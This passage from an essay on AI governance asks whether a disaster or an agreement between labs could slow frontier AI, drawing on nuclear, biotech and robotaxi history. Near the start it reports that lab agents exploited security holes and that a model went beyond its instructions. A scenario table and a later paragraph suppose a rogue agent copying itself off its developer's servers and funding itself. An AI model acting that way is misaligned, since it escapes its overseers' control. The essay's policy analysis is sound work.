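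They also think AI developers are badly placed to learn from accidents. In 1967 a fire during a ground rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable causes to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, flammable materials and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. But when a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Events in 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI found and repaired the security holes its agents had used, but its next model again went beyond its instructions.

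In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to alarming AI behaviour as a "collective shrug". That description is less fair now, because weak systems have since led labs to stop some training and many lab employees to ask for a slowdown. Governments have done much less.

Some campaigners for a pause add that a disaster changes minds only if people already have a way to understand it. If an AI system caused the deaths of hospital patients, for example, the first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and faulty software at another. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have moved on. The campaigners conclude that they must explain the danger beforehand, as they would if no disaster were coming. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the invasion of Iraq after the 2001 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some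 officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the attacks as an opportunity.

### Conditions for a warning shot that works

AI governance researchers who favour a halt have published eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce effective policy:

- It has to be likely enough to happen at all.
- It has to come early enough for a response to matter.
- People have to feel its effects, as well as read about them.
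- It has to be sudden, because people get used to gradual change.
- It has to surprise people, or they will not rethink what they believe.
- People have to blame AI for it.
- It has to make them hostile to further AI development.
- A suitable policy has to be ready, with people in a position to promote it.

The number of deaths is not one of the conditions. Three Mile Island had no confirmed deaths but met most of them, partly because the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. Covid killed somewhere between 15 million and 35 million people but did not meet the conditions on blame and policy.

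The table applies the conditions to three imagined disasters. The first two columns largely follow the researchers' assessment, but the third column and the whole last row are judgements.

| Condition | AI-aided pandemic | Collapse of infrastructure | Rogue agent stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Plausible, since hackers have already cut off power and fuel | Small versions happened in 2026 |
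| Early enough | Doubtful, because the emergency would occupy governments while AI advanced | Probably | Yes |
| Felt | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops for days | Weakly, with no victims |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks worsen gradually | Yes |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if the damage is extreme | Less so since 2026 |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Likely | Yes, if the lab discloses it |
| Hostility to more AI | Weak, because AI would help find treatments | Weak, because defenders use AI too | Strongest |
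| Policy ready | Checks on orders of DNA | Security standards for utilities | Outside audits and limits on training |

In a pandemic, the hardest condition to meet would be establishing that AI was to blame. Scientists still disagree about where Covid came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for suspicious requests, but it may not have kept those records. The attacker could also have spread the work over many accounts or used an open-weight model on a private computer.

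Attacks on infrastructure are easier to trace, and people feel their effects quickly. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. The Ukrainian attack was technically harder, but the American one drew more attention because drivers queued for petrol. Neither led anyone to restrict computing. After an AI-driven attack, companies would want better AI to defend themselves. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when it disclosed that hackers had used Claude.

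A disaster caused by a rogue AI agent would offer the most relevant lesson, because it would implicate the labs most directly. If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, earned money to pay for them, and ran for two weeks before investigators shut it down, nobody could blame a terrorist or a foreign army. But ordinary people would feel this disaster least, because nobody would have died, and the lab could present the shutdown as proof that its safeguards worked.

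If a disaster had to meet all eight conditions to stop the race, and had an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it would have about a 17% chance of meeting them all (0.8<sup>8</sup>). That estimate is too low, because the conditions are linked and a severe disaster would be likely to meet several of them at once. But a disaster that fails to meet even one, such as blame, may have little effect on the race even if it meets the rest.

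### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

People who expect a disaster to stop AI rely heavily on the example of the American nuclear industry. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts every reactor American buyers ordered.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors able to operate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 55 |
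| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 78 |
| 1983–1990 | 0 | 20 | 112 |

Reactor orders stopped after the accident, but they had already fallen from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975. Utilities made 53 of the 124 recorded cancellations (43%) before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40%.

Koomey and Hultman (2011) list other reasons in an earlier article on the accident's effects. Growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7% a year before the early 1970s to about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made plants that take many years to build extremely expensive. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

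Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing in a working paper that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, which officials had once hoped would reach 1,000 plants by 2000. The timing of the orders counts against this as a full explanation, though the accident may have prevented a recovery in the 1980s. Later projects also suggest that cost mattered a great deal. In 2017, two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors after delays and cost overruns, and the estimate for another pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

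The official response was quick, and parts of it lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted no full-power operating licences in 1979, two in 1980 and four in 1981. According to its own history, it put two resident inspectors at every plant and had doubled its inspection hours by the early 1980s. It had been trying out resident inspectors since 1974, so the policy was ready. By 1994, the industry was complaining that such rules were pricing nuclear power out of the market, and in 1995 the Commission adopted a policy meant to ease "unnecessary burdens".

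State bans followed a similar pattern. Rhode Island restricted new reactors in 1974 and California in 1976, mainly because the country had nowhere to store nuclear waste permanently, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Other states joined after the accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, an industry guide, lists eight states that still enforce such limits, many of which will lapse only when certain conditions are met.

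None of this stopped the reactors that utilities had already built or nearly finished. American nuclear plants generated more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979. A ban on new AI training runs would likewise leave existing models in use. But a frontier training run takes months, while a reactor takes five years or more to build, so new models would stop appearing much sooner.

### Chernobyl and the countries that kept building

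The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. The reactor burned in the open air and spread radioactive dust over much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. After the accident, growth in the number of operating reactors fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year in democracies, and by at most 0.3 in other countries.

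The researchers estimate that the world has 389 fewer reactors than it would have had without the Chernobyl accident, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. That is almost as many as operate today, and it is probably too high, because the study counts reactors when they start operating, years after their owners ordered them. The U.S. reactors that opened in the early 1980s were ordered during the boom before 1975, and openings would have dwindled around 1990 even without Chernobyl. Yet the study attributes 44% of the lost years of life to the United States, which by a rough calculation implies about 170 of the missing reactors, although nobody there had ordered a reactor in the eight years before the accident. Worldwide, the number of new plants under construction has fallen since 1975, according to the German research institute DIW Berlin.

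The study is more persuasive about who used the accident against nuclear power. After 1986, American politicians who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' union gave more speeches against it. Chernobyl helped opponents who were already organised and stood to gain from nuclear power's decline. AI's opponents include some unions, publishers and neighbours of data centres, but few of them would profit from its decline as directly as coal and oil companies profited from fewer reactors.

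Other countries continued with nuclear power. Even Chernobyl's remaining reactors kept running, the last until 2000. RenewEconomy (2026) lists five countries or territories that have given up nuclear power: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan. The world had 404 operating reactors in January 2026, only 34 fewer than at the 2002 peak, although nuclear power's share of electricity has roughly halved since 1996.

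Reactor construction has moved east. China had 64 working reactors and 37 under construction in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. When democracies stopped building reactors, they lost their lead and the technology continued elsewhere. Governments could tolerate this with power stations, but American officials who see AI as a contest with China say they could not tolerate it with AI.

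### One company's accident

A more recent case involved AI directly. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

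Cruise's main competitor was Waymo, owned by Alphabet. California let Waymo expand into Los Angeles in March 2024, five months after the Cruise accident. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025.

Regulators and customers treated the accident as Cruise's failure, partly because of how the company behaved afterwards, and the race went on with one fewer competitor. Something similar could happen after a disaster at one AI lab, especially if rivals could show that their safeguards would have prevented it. But if the harm were much greater, or came from a weakness that all the labs share, rivals would find it harder to argue that the failure was one lab's alone.

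### A pause on dangerous viruses

Research that makes viruses more infectious or more deadly, often called gain-of-function research, has been paused twice. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year and ended when the researchers themselves declared that it had served its purpose.

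In October 2014 the US government imposed its own pause on funding for projects that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It acted after several safety failures at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials let 10 of them resume early. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for each risky project.

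The pause covered only work paid for by the US government, so laboratories with other funding could continue. It followed near misses in which nobody fell ill, which shows that governments sometimes act before a disaster. Yet when Covid raised the possibility of a laboratory leak, no worldwide ban followed. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unchecked around the world, and think a ban may have become harder because the subject was politicised. By then the United States was moving to restrict its own funding, five years after the pandemic began.

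### Shocks that start races

The Soviet satellite Sputnik harmed no one, but it spurred on the American satellite programme in 1957. Americans had already read about Soviet hydrogen bombs and a long-range missile test that August without much public alarm. A satellite passing overhead made the same facts feel urgent. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress had passed a law putting large sums into science education. By 1959, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, had about tripled.

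Sputnik frightened Americans because a rival had built it. An AI disaster could have the same effect if a foreign government caused it. If Chinese military hackers used AI to shut down American hospitals, for example, the attack would demonstrate both the danger of AI and China's skill with it. The public would probably blame China more than the technology, and officials would likely demand better American AI before they considered a slowdown.

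Armed forces tend to keep using a technology even when civilians stop adopting it. American buyers ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, but the US Navy put all 18 of its Ohio-class nuclear submarines into service between 1981 and 1997. There is also a humanitarian argument for military AI, because Ukraine's generals say robots have reduced their soldiers' casualties. Even strict rules on civilian AI might therefore leave the government-funded part of the race unaffected.

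### What separated stops from pauses

| Shock | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu experiments, 2012 | One kind of research, by agreement among scientists | 1 year | Other virus research |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | New operating licences | About 1 year | Construction of plants already under way |
| Laboratory mishaps, 2014 | US funding for 21 projects | Up to 3 years | Work with other funding |
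| Cruise accident, 2023 | One company's robotaxis | For good | Waymo's robotaxis |
| Slow demand and high costs, then Three Mile Island | Orders for new US reactors | About 30 years | Reactors in Asia, naval reactors |

The stops that lasted were in businesses already in trouble. Utilities had too much capacity and faced ruinous interest rates, and General Motors was losing money on a project with a stronger competitor. In each case, an accident added another reason to leave. In the short pauses, the people who wanted to continue still had money and a purpose, and officials or the researchers soon found conditions for restarting.

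By this measure AI in late 2026 is unlike nuclear power in 1979, because customers want more of it and the labs' revenue has kept growing after every incident so far. But the labs and their suppliers depend increasingly on borrowed money. A disaster during a credit squeeze would come closest to the conditions that ended American reactor orders, since lenders could refuse to finance the next data centre even without a new law. If money were plentiful, a disaster would more likely lead to a pause and stricter rules.

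It also matters who has to agree before work can restart. American reactors already needed a government licence before the accident, so officials could stop them by not granting one. Scientists who depended on federal grants were in a similar position. The AI labs restarted training in 2026 under their own rules. The United States has no general licence for training a frontier model, so after a disaster Congress would have to create one, or the president would have to use an existing power.

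Finally, customers need something else to buy before they can abandon a technology. Utilities could build coal and gas plants instead of reactors, and passengers could hire Waymo or a human driver. A company that relies on AI agents will mostly replace one lab's model with another's. A disaster would therefore shift business to rival labs unless the government restricted all the labs together.

### Forecasts

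In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was about 2% among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, and about 12% among AI specialists. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 12% is about 0.16% a year. Both estimates date from before ChatGPT and the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the risk in the next few years.

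They also don't give the odds of a smaller disaster. Small earthquakes and wars are far more common than large ones. If AI disasters followed that pattern, one that killed thousands would be much more likely than one that killed hundreds of millions. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI disasters will come in a steady range of sizes. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think the world could pass from minor incidents to an irreversible catastrophe with little in between.

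The response to such a disaster is even harder to forecast. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought it equally plausible that a disaster would delay powerful AI or bring it closer. He was more confident that a world handling AI badly would not start handling it well because of a disaster, unless it was already close to doing so.

Much depends on how quickly AI advances. Suppose the chance of a disaster large enough to change policy is 10% a year, an invented figure. If an AI able to build its own successor exists by the end of 2028, as Jack Clark thinks more likely than not, the chance that the disaster comes first is only about 20%. Over ten years, it would be about 65%. A slowdown caused by chips, money or data would therefore also raise the chance that a warning comes while people can still act on it.

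## Could the companies and governments agree to slow down, and would the agreement hold?

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both leading labs called for common limits on AI development, without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out principles for a federal law. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people. Any such agreement has to settle what it limits, who checks compliance, and what happens to a lab that breaks it. Most proposals leave at least one of these undecided.

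### From a six-month pause to a waiting period

In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No lab paused and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

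OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested a yearly cap on how fast the best models may improve. An international body modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, would inspect any project above a certain size, and could find such projects by tracking chips and electricity.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. In his September essay, he compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

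Calls to slow down came faster in 2026. In June, Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. In July, employees of the labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The petition calls for an international framework, which governments would still have to negotiate.

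Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with about the same access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that did not commit his company to anything.

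The November essay turns much of this into an outline for a law. Labs would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, and government agencies or licensed auditors would test it. Labs would also be required to host embedded evaluators. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The law would also stop labs from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety and security had caught up. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei also considered limiting the compute labs use to improve capabilities, but prefers capability thresholds.

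Others want a complete halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Researchers who favour a halt have drafted a full international agreement that could hold back advanced AI for decades. It would come into force in stages and depend on locating and monitoring the world's AI chips.

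### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's plan needs a number that every lab can measure. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants labs to promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss, so the loss is the "log-perplexity". A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

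OpenAI measures this on internal code that it has kept out of training. The scores in the table come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The probabilities are calculated from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

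| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which |

A perplexity limit has two advantages. It could apply before a training run starts, because labs can predict a large model's loss from a series of small ones, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a finished model. It would also cover gains from better methods, which a limit on compute would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around.

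Perplexity measures only pre-training progress, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and could do far more.

Comparing labs would be hard even if they all used the same test text, because they split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has to predict more text per token. Measuring the loss per character would fix much of this, but someone would have to keep the shared text secret from the labs. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports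 that Microsoft's AI chief doubts the scores are comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, adds that even perfectly aligned AI would need a ceiling, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve. To go above the first ceiling, a lab would have to show that people can still monitor its models. Pachocki suggests that one milestone could be a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI has not said where the first ceiling should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

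### What governments have signed

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes a four-layer system of oversight that relies on self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that the system covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of this limits how fast a lab may develop AI, though the labs agreed to develop common standards, and Altman wants those discussions to include perplexity.

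Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

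| Proposal or agreement | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4, for six months | Left open | Governments impose a moratorium |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yearly growth in capability | International inspectors | Left open |
| Employees' petition, July 2026 | The pace of AI development | For governments to negotiate | For governments to negotiate |
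| Amodei's proposed law | Training and release past thresholds; use of new models in AI research | An agency, auditors and embedded evaluators | The agency can block the model |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Perplexity, alongside other tests | Left open | Left open |
| White House accord | Nothing about pace | Auditors and company boards | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing | Each government reports its own incidents | No penalty |
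| Draft treaty for a halt | Most advanced AI development | Monitors who track chips | Other signatories must act |

Only Amodei's outline fills all three columns with something a legislature could enact soon, but it would bind only labs subject to American law.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of the rules it wants. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, along with dozens of engineers who had been improving its models' capabilities. It trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes the models' weights harder to steal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*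 reports that Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. The shortest wait Amodei wants in law is more than four times as long, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

At the extreme, the six-week delay would stop a lab's progress for 42 days while an equal rival continued. If time horizons double every four months, or 122 days, the rival's horizon would then be 2<sup>42/122</sup>, or 1.27, times as long as the lab's. The rival could handle tasks of about 20 hours when the lab could handle tasks of 16. With the faster doubling time of 89 days that METR measured, the rival's horizon would be 39% longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress amounts to nearly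 two points, in a year when three points separated the best labs.

Anthropic is still doing smaller research runs during the pause, which Amodei says will make up some of the delay but by no means all of it. It can also keep improving existing models through RL. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a new generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. The pause therefore sets Anthropic back less than a complete standstill would, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

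If every lab had to wait the same length of time, none would fall behind the others by waiting. This is the main commercial argument for putting the wait into law, and it explains why Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait when acting alone but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone.

### Would the waiting period slow anything?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which Anthropic is six models away from one it can't control. Six 14-day waits would delay that model by 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85, and that the driver should stop the car.

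Even 84 days is too high an estimate of the delay, because a lab can keep doing research with its older models during each wait. The real delay depends on how much the new model would have sped up the work. If it would have sped up research by 20%, a 14-day wait delays research by about two days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 10 to 15. If it would have doubled the speed, the same waits delay research by 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

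The rule would thus barely slow the labs at present, so people who think the labs are already going too fast find it useless. It would slow them more as recursive self-improvement (RSI) grew stronger. Amodei compares it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which is a fair description of what it could do against a sudden acceleration.

Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one lab's good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that staying in front to exert this influence also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that the "top" Anthropic is aiming for is "still woefully inadequate"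 and that a lab could set an example from second place.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't, a position debated under the name "SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He counts Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, on his side, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, on the other. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to argue against stopping. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% when someone else does, then leaving the race makes a good outcome less likely.

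Whether Anthropic should stop alone depends on whether stopping would persuade others. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. On the reader's numbers, Anthropic should stop alone only if this had more than a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. If Anthropic were only two percentage points safer than its rivals, a 6% chance would be enough. Much of the disagreement is about how much better one lab's superintelligence would be than another's, which nobody has a way to measure.

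### Who could check?

The programmer who writes Tech Trenches has little patience with AI companies' warnings and asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay happened. Nobody outside saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, saying it had put off a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The programmer sees the disclosure as a reason for some trust, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also as a sign that Anthropic later presented a known business risk as a moral example.

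Some limits are easier to check than others. A very large training run needs hundreds of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a city, and outsiders can see data centres being built. They can't see whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, but a government with access to the site and its records could find out. A ban on using one model for one kind of research is far harder to check, because breaking it leaves no trace outside the company. The company also decides which research counts as improving capabilities, and some research is hard to classify. For instance, training an agent to follow complicated instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

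This is why Amodei puts embedded evaluators first. He points to banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators with employee-like access could read the records of what a model did in its first 14 days. But METR's report on Anthropic shows how much evaluators still depend on the company they are evaluating, since Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the report. Unlike government supervisors, invited evaluators can only request documents.

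Employees are another check, because many people who had just petitioned for a slowdown would have to stay silent about any large secret breach of a pledge. A reader of StanislavKrym's post expects somebody to blow the whistle on a fake pause. That seems likely for a fake six-week delay, but less likely for a quiet exception to a 14-day rule.

A treaty needs stronger verification than an agreement between companies, because states hide things better than companies do. The strongest tool would be tracking chips, since a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and could record where each goes. Chips that companies and governments already own would be harder to trace. Cheating would also have to be detected quickly, since the race models suggest that restraint lasts only if a cheat can't build up a lead in secret.

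### Why the labs can't simply agree among themselves

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If the five leading labs promised each other to improve their models more slowly, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the promise much like a cartel's limit on output. Good motives may not protect the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

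Amodei alludes to antitrust law when he writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Each lab can lawfully slow down on its own, and labs can campaign together for a law. They can probably also share safety tests, as long as they don't use them as a pretext for holding back products. Congress could exempt a slowdown from antitrust law, or impose the same limit on every lab, which would make an agreement unnecessary. The president also has some power to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which protects them against antitrust suits, but Trump does not want to sponsor a slowdown agreement.

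The legal risk may help explain why, in their latest pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced separate actions and invited others to copy them. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival did the same, as Tech Trenches points out, but its November steps have no such condition.

### China and the labs that decline

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of China. If the American lead is six to twelve months, as he estimates, a six-week pause would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. A 60-to-90-day wait would use up less of the lead than a full pause of the same length, because the labs would keep working during it.

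Amodei wants to protect the American lead while the labs slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's steps for pacing development are too small, but agrees with him about protecting the lead. He supports three bills on chip exports and security that Amodei has endorsed, and thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

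These measures make a treaty harder to reach. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as quoted by Alberto Romero, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Chinese official who read the September essay would find both an invitation to cooperate and a plan to keep China behind. Arms-control treaties have usually worked between rivals who each had something to give up, and a country that is behind and short of chips would give up its chance to catch up if it agreed to slow down.

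Followers also gain from a slowdown even if they don't cheat. If the leaders stop at a threshold and wait for better monitoring, the others can keep advancing until they reach it, so they catch up, as they would in a plateau. If the limit later fails, several labs of nearly equal strength resume the race from the same point, which is the most dangerous situation in some race models. But Chinese labs rely partly on American models and methods, so slowing the leaders would eventually slow these labs too.

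In the United States, the labs that have offered the least are a problem for any voluntary scheme. Common Dreams notes that Amodei's proposal has more detail and firmer limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer agreeing to OpenAI's perplexity limit in OpenAI's post or in TechCrunch's report on it. Google's autumn releases show what a rival can do while others hold back. A law would bind all American companies, but a lab could still do some of its research in another country unless the law also applied there.

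### Would the slowdown end in a sudden jump?

An old objection to pauses is the compute overhang. If labs stop training bigger models but keep buying chips, they can train a much bigger model the day the pause ends. Several small steps that people can study may be safer than one large one. In February 2023, OpenAI gave the overhang as one reason to prefer building powerful AI sooner.

The size of the jump depends on what else stops during a ban on new frontier models. Suppose a lab's compute normally grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose also that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The table shows how much of the lost progress the lab could recover once a one-year ban ended.

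| During the year's ban | Growth in compute | Improvement in methods | Lost progress the lab can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue as before | 4x | 3x | 100% |
| Chips continue; research goes at half speed | 4x | 1.7x | 78% |
| Chips continue; research stops | 4x | none | 56% |
| Chip purchases slow; research stops | 2x | none | 28% |

Defenders of a pause can point to the lower rows. New methods come from experiments, so a limit that covers experiments also slows the improvement of algorithms. Labs would probably buy fewer chips if they could not sell better models, and investors would lend them less. Even in the top row, the lab needs months to use its stockpile, and safety researchers have had an extra year to study existing models.

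The reply works only for a strict ban. A rule that stops large training runs but allows experiments, as Anthropic's delay does, leaves a lab close to the top row. Inspectors also find experiments the hardest to detect. The overhang from a six-week pause is small in any case, because with compute growing fourfold a year, the lab restarts with about 17% more than it had.

Limits that rise in steps avoid most of the overhang because the lab never restarts from a long standstill. Pachocki's series of perplexity limits would work this way if each interval were short. A waiting period creates hardly any overhang because training continues throughout.

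### Who gains from a law, and who could pass one

Other critics think the labs' proposals are self-serving. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping an industry's rules to keep competitors out. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the labs, complained the same year that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. According to a Semafor report cited by UA.News, an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

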